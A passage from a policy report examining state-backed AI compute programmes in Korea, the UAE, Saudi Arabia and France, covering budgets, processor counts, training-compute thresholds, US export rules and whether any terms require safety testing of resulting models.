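The Artificial Analysis scores are more informative. Motif 3 scored 47, tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. mt.co.kr's *Second round of the extended match* reports that the ministry's comparison listed scores of 63 for Claude Opus, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6, and that a team needed more than 57 to meet the 95 percent target. The best Korean model had about three quarters of the leaders' score. The ministry said only that the other three had scored above 31, about half the leaders' score. These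 fractions are rough because the index isn't a linear measure of ability, but none of the four models was near the target.

The ministry had eliminated the team closest to it. Motif's model did worse on usability and practical application, which Ryu said accounted for much of the 75 points outside the Artificial Analysis index. Scores differed by at most 4 points on benchmarks and 5 on user experience, so a team could lose more on user experience than it gained on benchmarks. Motif's rivals had also accused it of tuning its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry deducted no points. The ministry rejected Motif's formal objection in September.

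This may be a reasonable way to choose models for Korean offices and factories, but it is less suited to catching up with the frontier. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

For the third round, each surviving team has about 1,000 Nvidia B200s, up from about 768 in the first half of the year. The ministry values six months' rental of these processors at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. The round runs from September to the end of January. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilisation, as assumed earlier, a single training run using all the processors for those five months would take about 1.2×10^25 FLOP. That is slightly above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of Korea's. A finalist with the same processors for the whole of 2027 would reach 2.8×10^25. To pass 10^26, a team would have to add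 its own processors, which is feasible for a company like SK Telecom but probably not for a start-up.

### The frontier project

Ryu traces the change of plan to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. He said in an interview published by 이 (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, that the ministry had consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and that they agreed the competition had moved to a different level. The idea therefore predates the American directive that cut off access to Mythos 5, although the directive can only have strengthened the case for it. Bae has argued that Korea needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). He has also cited cyber threats and scientific problems that earlier models could not solve.

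The new project differs from the contest in size and in how the state pays. The government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) as equity, so it would own a share of whatever company or consortium builds the model. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that about 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the ministry's budget proposal allots 3.85 trillion won to the processors, and the data should come to about a trillion tokens. That is a tenth of what SK Telecom used for A.X K1, so the data money is presumably for scarce, high-quality material to add to a much larger body of text.

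The budget of 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 processors is surprisingly high. It works out at 385 million won, or about $285,000, per processor, while Woodward and Rogoyski's cost for a large cluster implies $30,000 to $50,000. Either the budget covers much more than the chips, such as servers, networking, a building and several years of electricity, or the ministry is counting processors in larger units than Nvidia does. In the second case, the cluster would be more powerful than 10,000 single Rubins.

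Taken at face value, this is the 10,000-Rubin allocation worked out earlier, which would reach 10^26 operations in about 72 days and half of Grok 4's compute in six months. It would be the first Korean public allocation large enough to take one model past the threshold in the country's AI Basic Act without private help. Officials have described the goal in two ways. The Korea Herald reports it as a model on a par with global frontier models, while Nam describes it as one that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The second goal is much more plausible with 10,000 processors. It is unclear from either account whether the Korean model would itself be open.

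#### Who would build it

At first the ministry considered giving the frontier project to the two winners of the existing contest. Bae told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that this would look like favouritism, because the contest provides about 1,000 processors per company and the frontier project would provide 10,000 or more (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The ministry therefore decided to hold a new open call and to invest through equity rather than a grant. Another reason for equity, according to Ryu, is that the public could share in the returns.

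Companies that never took part in the contest may apply. The two finalists can join the frontier project or concentrate on industry-specific versions of their existing models, and they keep the 1,000 processors promised for 2027 either way. Ryu thought they deserved some consideration if they joined, but had not decided how much. One option is a special purpose company, set up only for this project, in which the state and several developers would hold shares.

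Private investors have to match the state's money. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the total at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies. He worried that the government would pressure firms to contribute. The total is about $12 billion, roughly 4 percent of what Leicht estimates a middle-power frontier effort would cost.

The application criteria took longer than planned. In early October the ministry expected to publish an outline by the end of the month. On 14 October the columnist 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still didn't know how the government would choose or support them. On 23 October Bae had not decided whether to set up a special purpose company. Ryu planned to issue the call once the National Assembly had approved the budget, choose the recipient after the third-round results, in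 February 2027 at the earliest, and start work soon afterwards. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives March as the starting date.

In his October interview, Ryu said the open questions were which company would anchor the project, how several companies might combine, and how to structure the investment. His list did not include safety testing, protection of the weights against theft, or government access to the model, though the call may still cover them. As a shareholder, the government could demand information and, with a large enough stake, influence when the model is released. But it would also have a financial interest in releasing the model early.

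Critics have mostly attacked the planning. Park charges that the ministry had only a three-page document to justify its budget, according to 송 (2026), in *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문"*. Bae said on 6 October that he had proposed the project himself, that it was still at the idea stage and that some minutes had not been written up, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the older contest has a future, since companies and public bodies will prefer a frontier model if Korea builds one. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because the frontier will have moved by next year. His objection seems the more serious one, given how quickly the contest's 95 percent target became unreachable.

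### The December budget

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The money for frontier AI depends on one of the budget's most disputed parts, the Future Response Fund. 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September that the 4.7 trillion won would come through this new fund, which saves and invests the extra tax revenue from Korea's semiconductor boom. The parties agreed to create the fund but cut its spending programmes from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026).

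The frontier project's budget appears not to have been cut. 임 (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, reports that the Assembly moved eleven programmes worth 6.9 trillion won from the fund to other budgets, and the ones he names are family benefits, housing for young people and the relocation of public institutions. The fund's account for new sources of growth, which most likely holds the frontier money, has 13.7 trillion won. The day after the vote, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, still put the AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, the total the ministry had requested in September. It is very likely that the full 4.7 trillion won for the frontier project survived, but not certain, because none of these reports lists the project separately.

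Paying for a second generation of processors may be harder. The Assembly's budget office expects tax revenue to exceed its long-term trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. The fund will have reserves of about 129 trillion won, but family and youth programmes that need money every year will compete for them. The Assembly also lets the government change at most 20 percent of a major spending item without its approval, down from 30 percent.

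Safety gets a very small part of the money. In October Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing party, obtained the ministry's figures for 2027, which allocate more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) puts the ratio at 224 to 1. The entire safety allocation was smaller than the 40 billion won that the ministry counts for one team's processors over six months. The 2027 figures predate the Assembly's amendments. Spending on safety doesn't need to match spending on processors, since a test costs far less than a training run. But if the contest or the frontier project adds testing conditions, somebody will have to pay the people who run the tests.

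The ministry also plans to spend 250 billion won on "AI for everyone", which will offer the whole population a chatbot and AI agents based on Korean models. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run the service. The budget includes rent for about 2,000 B200s, which officials think can serve 10 million people a day. This public compute will run models rather than train them, so it brings Korea no closer to the frontier, but it could give a large share of the population access to a state-backed model soon after the model's release.

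### A state-backed model for cyberattack and defence

Naver Cloud, disqualified from one government competition in January, won another in September. Its consortium of 32 companies and institutions beat one led by SK Telecom for a contract to build a cybersecurity model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the state will provide up to 256 B200 processors for ten months. The consortium includes the Financial Security Institute and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a subsidiary of the national electricity company.

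The consortium plans two models, one for defence based on Naver's HyperCLOVA X and one specialising in offensive capabilities based on LG's EXAONE. Together they are meant to detect, analyse and respond to attacks. The training data, about 830 terabytes, will come partly from organisations that run critical infrastructure and industrial systems. The consortium will then test the models in seven sectors, including energy, finance, telecommunications and defence.

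The second model has a sound defensive justification, because a model that can find a way into a power company's network can help the company identify what to repair. It would also help an attacker get in. This dual-use model is the clearest example in the Korean programs of the state deliberately paying for a dangerous capability, whereas a model in the national contest might acquire hacking skill as a by-product of getting better at programming.

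At the same 40 percent utilisation, the public processors alone would supply about 6×10^24 FLOP in ten months, which is below every threshold discussed so far. Naver Cloud is adding 4,000 B200s of its own and LG is adding 256 older H200s, so the state is providing only about 6 percent of the chips. Threatening to withdraw the state's chips would give the government little leverage. It has more leverage through the contract and through the infrastructure operators whose data and networks the consortium needs.

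The announcement did not specify who may use the offensive model, whether the developers may publish its weights, or whether anyone outside the consortium must test it before the seven sectors start using it. The ministry intended to sign the contract, which could include these terms, later in September. Anthropic, by contrast, limited Mythos 5 to selected partners from the start.

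## The Gulf: state-owned companies and licensed American chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each put state money into a few companies, rather than running a contest as Korea does. These companies buy the processors, build the data centres and decide who uses them. They need American permission to buy Nvidia's best chips, so the US Commerce Department can set terms before anyone trains a model. The terms it has published concern where the chips go and who uses them, and none requires a test of the resulting models.

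### From state funds to processors

In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is HUMAIN, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that Aramco, the national oil company, has a 49 percent stake. On 8 November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund signed two loans to HUMAIN, one of up to $293 million for processors drawing about 25 megawatts and one of up to $373 million for substations and power lines. The power equipment could supply 1 gigawatt, forty times what those processors need.

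The main buyer in the UAE is G42, an AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's subsidiary Khazna builds data centres, and another, Core42, sells cloud computing. G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI developers and infrastructure.

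### Capacity built and capacity announced

In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which a consortium led by G42 would build with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

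By 8 December 2026, Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4 percent of the campus's. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt site in Ajman (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

HUMAIN is further behind. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea. In October, HUMAIN was still seeking a contractor for a site in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). For its largest planned campus, of 6 gigawatts, a contractor had been chosen only for basic infrastructure (MEED, *Contractor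 wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

| Site | Announced capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW, including 1,000 MW for Stargate UAE | Buildings for 200 MW finished, commissioning under way |
| Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| HUMAIN and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1,500 MW | First 100 MW under construction |
| HUMAIN, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender |
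| HUMAIN's largest campus | 6,000 MW | Infrastructure contractor chosen |

Even the finished part of the Abu Dhabi campus, at 200 megawatts, is large for a sovereign compute program. It could power roughly 39,000 to 80,000 processors, based on the power per processor that Noetra and Nvidia give for their designs, compared with 10,000 in Korea's planned frontier project. If the processors are Blackwell chips, they equal about 5 to 10 percent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

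### Tenants and domestic users

Most of this capacity seems to be for American companies or for running American models. According to Reuters, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. G42 describes the campus as a source of computing capacity and fast inference for the wider region. Both descriptions are mainly about serving finished models to users, though neither rules out training.

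According to press reports in May 2025, a draft US–UAE agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with roughly a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Microsoft, which already operates in the country under American licences, said in November 2025 that these covered chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. It said it was using its chips there to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

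HUMAIN also leases some of its capacity. In October 2026 it announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an American customer it did not name. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the whole expansion at about 27,000 processors, with the first Blackwell Ultra chips due in the last quarter of 2026 and Rubin chips in 2027. If the processors are divided in proportion to power, about 11,000 would be left for other users. Working together at the Blackwell rate used earlier, these could reach 10^26 operations in about four months, but HUMAIN says they are for businesses and developers generally. DataVolt is more openly commercial. Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reports that the company wants to sell compute abroad from NEOM, the development that includes Oxagon.

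An American lab that rents a Gulf data centre brings its own safety framework and its existing relationship with American government testers, but a Gulf developer training models in the same data centre may have neither. G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute have made voluntary safety pledges, but these are not terms of the chip sales.

### War damage and the new plan for the campus

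The Gulf states had long advertised themselves as safe places for expensive infrastructure. After the Iran war began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon was still reporting disruption to its regional cloud services in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

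Reuters reported in September that Emirati officials were revising the 5-gigawatt plan. Four of its sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. The first phase would go ahead on the original site with added protection. Officials were also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how close they were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

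Dispersal could also make the remaining 4 gigawatts less useful for frontier training, even if the UAE builds all of them. The processors in a training run exchange data constantly, so it is easiest to keep them in one place. Developers can train across several sites with very fast links, but separate sites suit inference better because each can answer its own users' requests. The first gigawatt would still be enough for a very large training run.

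Air defences don't prevent the theft of model weights. A company that serves a model from a Gulf data centre normally has to keep a copy of the weights there, so an intruder could steal an American frontier model without taking any chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The United States faces both risks when its companies' models are located in the Gulf, which helps explain why its terms with Gulf companies focus on security.

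### How good the Gulf's own models are

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP. TII then turned to smaller models that are cheaper to run. The largest model in its Falcon-H1 family, released in 2025, has 34 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model released in January 2026, has 7 billion.

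Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, an adaptation of a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university then trained the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, and in January 2026 it released a reasoning model built on K2-V2. Training K2-V2 took about 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's.

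Two other model families, Jais and ALLaM, are mainly for Arabic speakers. MBZUAI develops Jais with a G42 subsidiary and the American chip company Cerebras. The largest Jais 2 model, released in December 2025, has 70 billion parameters. HUMAIN took over ALLaM from the Saudi data and AI authority, and in August 2025 it launched a chatbot that uses a 34-billion-parameter version.

None of these models was near the frontier in 2026. In August, Korea's Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, so every Gulf model on the index scored lower. The leading American models scored 61 to 63. Schwab and colleagues also count the UAE among the countries without a frontier developer. The Gulf models may do much better in Arabic than this general index suggests.

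Access to chips alone doesn't explain the gap. In November 2025, the United States allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell processors. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, these could repeat K2-V2's training run in under two days. In 37 days they could perform 10^26 operations, and in six months they could match the estimated 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. A state-backed developer in Abu Dhabi with exclusive use of them could train at close to frontier scale, though it would still need the staff and experiments that make a large run worthwhile.

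*Sovereign AI* (2025), by Singh and Sengupta of the consultancy Accenture, expresses part of this problem as an equation. A country's control over its AI models depends on what it spends on them directly, plus a term that multiplies its data capacity by its compute capacity, so if either capacity is near zero, the other adds almost nothing. The equation illustrates an argument and doesn't measure the two countries, but it fits what has happened so far. The Gulf has been buying compute much faster than it has acquired the other things a frontier developer needs.

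### What the United States asks in return for chips

American worries about G42 began with its ties to China. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have described both US intelligence warnings about the company and its chief executive's business relationships with Huawei and other Chinese firms. G42 cut its ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. It also removed its Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

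#### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The investment came with a binding contract, which the two companies called an assurance agreement and negotiated in consultation with both governments. It commits them to security standards, compliance with export controls, checks on customers, and responsible development and use of AI. The companies did not publish the contract when they announced the deal, so their exact duties are unclear. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who joined G42's board, said at the time that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London.

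The promise of responsible development comes closest of any term in these arrangements to covering what a model can do, but it is much weaker than a duty to let an independent body test a model before release. The company responsible for enforcing the promise owns shares in G42 and sells services through G42's data centres, so it would be penalising its own investment.

#### The 2025 approvals

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, approved purchases by G42 and HUMAIN. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said it was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance, but it did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended publishing the requirements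 as part of a clear plan for exports to the Gulf.

G42 partly described the controls on its licensed chips. It said the chips would be governed by its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of technical and compliance controls approved under Commerce Department guidelines. In February 2026, it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that, after a meeting in March, the State Department acknowledged that the system was operating and promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

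The State Department also said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture", presumably a shared view of what happens in the data centres. Four months earlier, G42 had said its licences built on a common operating picture that the two countries had already developed. The phrase may mean different things in the two statements. Without seeing the requirements, it is hard to know how much American officials can see.

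#### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the UAE much easier terms for receiving advanced AI chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42 receive the chips without a licence. It also exempts eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, whereas G42's approval eight months earlier covered at most 35,000.

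Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the approved list. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (National Law Review, 2026) says the rule mainly widens access to licence exceptions, and criticises press reports that it freed controlled goods from licensing. The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations, contractors or recipients of government grants. TII might qualify as an agency, but MBZUAI, as a university, has a weaker claim. Either could presumably still rent processors from G42, which has its own approval.

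G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become American companies or reapply. If they reapply, BIS will consider their compliance record and American security and foreign policy interests. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web. Such a sale would secure Abu Dhabi's chips by giving up its control of the company that operates them, an odd outcome for a sovereign compute program.

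The rule also weakened the most obvious way of attaching conditions. The 2025 "security and reporting requirements" were terms of particular licences, and those terms do not bind a company that needs no licence. BIS did not write the requirements into the July rule, though it may have kept them through a separate agreement with G42, and it can change the approved list.

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. BIS cites the UAE's support in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States among its reasons. Its promise to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX has drawn the most suspicion. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital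 currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule.

The July rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN still needs licences, so Commerce keeps a direct way to set conditions on its purchases.

#### Chinese customers

G42's commitments about China would mean little if Chinese companies could buy chips through a local branch or rent them remotely. According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is there, needs a licence for advanced chips even if it receives them in the UAE. The November rule on remote access then covered renting by requiring a licence for data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

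Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic this is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, so about 333 B200s reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

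This control also applies to G42, because being on the July list doesn't override restrictions based on how a buyer will use the chips. It takes effect far below any safety law's compute threshold. In six months at 40 percent utilisation, 333 B200s would perform about 4.7×10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. But the control depends on the customer's nationality, so an Emirati developer training a more dangerous model on a hundred times as many chips would face no restriction under it.

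The American chip rules also don't restrict the use of Chinese software. MBZUAI could adapt Alibaba's model for K2 Think because the model's weights were already public, and the rules would not prevent a Gulf company from doing the same with a more capable one. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China, which Reuters describes as one of the conditions for getting American chips, evidently allowed this.

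### Whether any of the terms cover the models

The July rule is the best evidence on this point, because BIS published the whole text. It contains no duty to evaluate a model, report a large training run or withhold dangerous weights. An approved company could use its licence-free chips to train a model with 10^26 operations and publish the weights the next day without breaking any condition in the rule. Existing restrictions on using American technology for weapons or for certain foreign militaries still apply, but they don't require anyone to find out what a model can do.

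The unpublished requirements from 2025 might include testing, but this seems unlikely. American officials and G42 have described the arrangements several times, always in terms of security, compliance and reporting, and both had reason to publicise any safety condition. The United States had similar priorities when it allowed some chip sales to China in January 2026. That rule, also in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen customers and block unauthorised remote users, and it limits shipments of each chip model to half the number its maker sells for use in the United States.

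The unenforced rule of January 2025 covered models as well as chips. Under it, countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations" would get access to large clusters and the best American models, but these mitigations were mostly measures to protect hardware and weights from theft. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the earlier rule, including the control on weights.

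#### What Commerce could add

The Commerce Department could, without a new law, require any company receiving approved chips to report training runs above a chosen size, whether the company or one of its customers does the training. G42 already monitors its data centres for the American government, so the extra work would be modest. The threshold would have to be nearer 10^25 operations than 10^26 to catch the Gulf's own models before they reach the frontier.

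A second condition could require the developer to let Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test such a model before release. Commerce could also bar the developer from publishing the weights until the tests were complete. The renewal of G42's approval in April 2027 and each new licence for HUMAIN are natural times to add these terms. The main sanction would be to refuse further deliveries, a serious threat to companies that have built only a small part of what they have announced.

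#### Why it might not

Testing is voluntary for American developers under the June 2026 executive order, so a mandatory test for Emirati models would hold a weaker developer to a stricter standard than OpenAI faces. It would also work against the Commerce Department's commercial aims. The department presented the 2025 approvals as a way to promote American dominance in AI, and it may worry that extra conditions would send buyers to Chinese suppliers.

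The Gulf governments would have their own objections. Testing requires close access to an unreleased model, and the testers would work for a government that promotes competing American companies and had just cut off foreign access to two of those companies' models. Stanford FSI discusses a similar bargain, in which the United States would guarantee access to its frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. It lists three obstacles: many countries don't trust American assurances, some have little to offer in exchange, and many see catastrophic risks as remote. The second obstacle hardly applies to the UAE, which has money, energy and a military relationship that Washington values, so it has more reason to expect a good offer and more power to refuse conditions.

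A more practical objection is that testing would rarely apply. Most of the chips will run American models, which their developers can have tested at home, and no known Gulf model has come near 10^26 operations. But the condition would therefore impose little burden, affecting perhaps a few training runs a year. It would also be easier to agree on before a Gulf company has a frontier model to protect. If American investors buy a majority of G42 before April, the company will have met the rule's test for keeping its chips, and Commerce will have lost its best opportunity to ask for anything else.

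## France: private data centres with public backing

Gulf money also pays for processors in France. During the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, mostly in data centres. Private companies and foreign funds were to provide almost all of it, and the UAE made the largest pledge, €30 to €50 billion. Three months later MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, agreed to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with the French developer Mistral AI, Nvidia and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance. Chatham House describes the project as Europe's largest AI campus.

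### What the state pays for

The French state pays for very little of this. Bpifrance plans to invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029, less than a tenth of the €109 billion headline sum, and it expects a return on that money. Direct purchases of compute are much smaller. An upgrade to Jean Zay, the national supercomputer for research, cost about €40 million. Alice Recoque, a much larger machine expected in 2027 according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), will cost about €550 million. The EU pays half of that, and France shares the rest with the Netherlands and Greece. According to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, France also plans to put €100 million into the EU's "gigafactories", the very large AI data centres for which the EU opened a tender in July. Even if France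 paid the entire half of Alice Recoque that the EU doesn't cover, these three items would total about €415 million, or 0.4 percent of the €109 billion.

The government also helps in ways that don't show up as spending. In 2025 it gave investors a list of 35 sites where they could build data centres quickly, and the state-owned electricity company EDF offered some of its land near existing power lines. This help is valuable because data centres can't run without a grid connection, but it goes to the companies that build them. An AI developer that later rents processors there may never need to ask the state for anything.

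### Mistral AI's money and processors

Mistral, founded in 2023, is the best test of whether this kind of backing can produce a frontier developer. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung led the round. Bpifrance, already a shareholder, took part again, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined as a new investor. Mistral did not say how much either invested, but they were among many investors, most of them private.

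Mistral has also borrowed privately to buy its own hardware. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*, reports a loan of $830 million in March for 13,800 Nvidia processors. That is about $60,000 each, a little above Woodward and Rogoyski's range for a large cluster and about a fifth of what Korea has budgeted per processor. If these are Blackwell chips running at the rate used earlier, the cluster could reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in nine days and the threshold of 10^26 in about three months. Measured by 16-bit speed, it still equals only about 2 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

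Mistral's larger plans depend on selling compute to others. In August it was selling multi-year shares in a gigawatt of capacity it hadn't yet built, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026). The buyers included the chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. In July, Microsoft had committed to a deal worth several billion dollars to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

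Judging by Noetra's and Nvidia's designs, a gigawatt could power 200,000 to 400,000 Rubin processors, which would be comparable to Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. But Mistral can't train on processors that its customers are using, so the sales that pay for the buildings also leave fewer processors for its own models. The state's role is small and indirect. Caisse des Dépôts helps make the project financeable by being a customer, but it doesn't reserve processors for Mistral's training the way Korea does for its contestants.

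### How close Mistral's models are to the frontier

Mistral's latest general-purpose models in September were Medium 3.5 and Small 4. In August, every Mistral model on the Artificial Analysis index scored below Motif 3, which a Korean start-up built with a modest loan of public processors. Mistral had much more money than the start-up but did not yet lead even among middle-power developers.

Mistral doesn't publish its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2×10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a fifth of California's threshold of 10^26. Mistral disclosed that it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 processors, and that 41 billion of the model's 675 billion parameters are active. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 3,000 H200s would take 96 days to reach the EU's threshold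 and more than two and a half years to reach California's. With 41 billion active parameters, the model would have reached the EU's threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens. It is hard to say whether Large 3 reached that threshold, but it is almost certainly well below California's.

At least one Mistral model has probably been large enough for the AI Act to presume systemic risk, but none is known to have reached California's threshold. One long training run on the new cluster could reach it.

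### What the state obtains from Mistral

In January 2026 the Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public research bodies use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's defence AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure under French control. Two months earlier, France and Germany had announced plans to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration.

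The ministry presented the defence agreement as a purchase and mentioned no right to examine new models before release. The contract may include one, but the ministry mainly wanted models that no foreign supplier could switch off.

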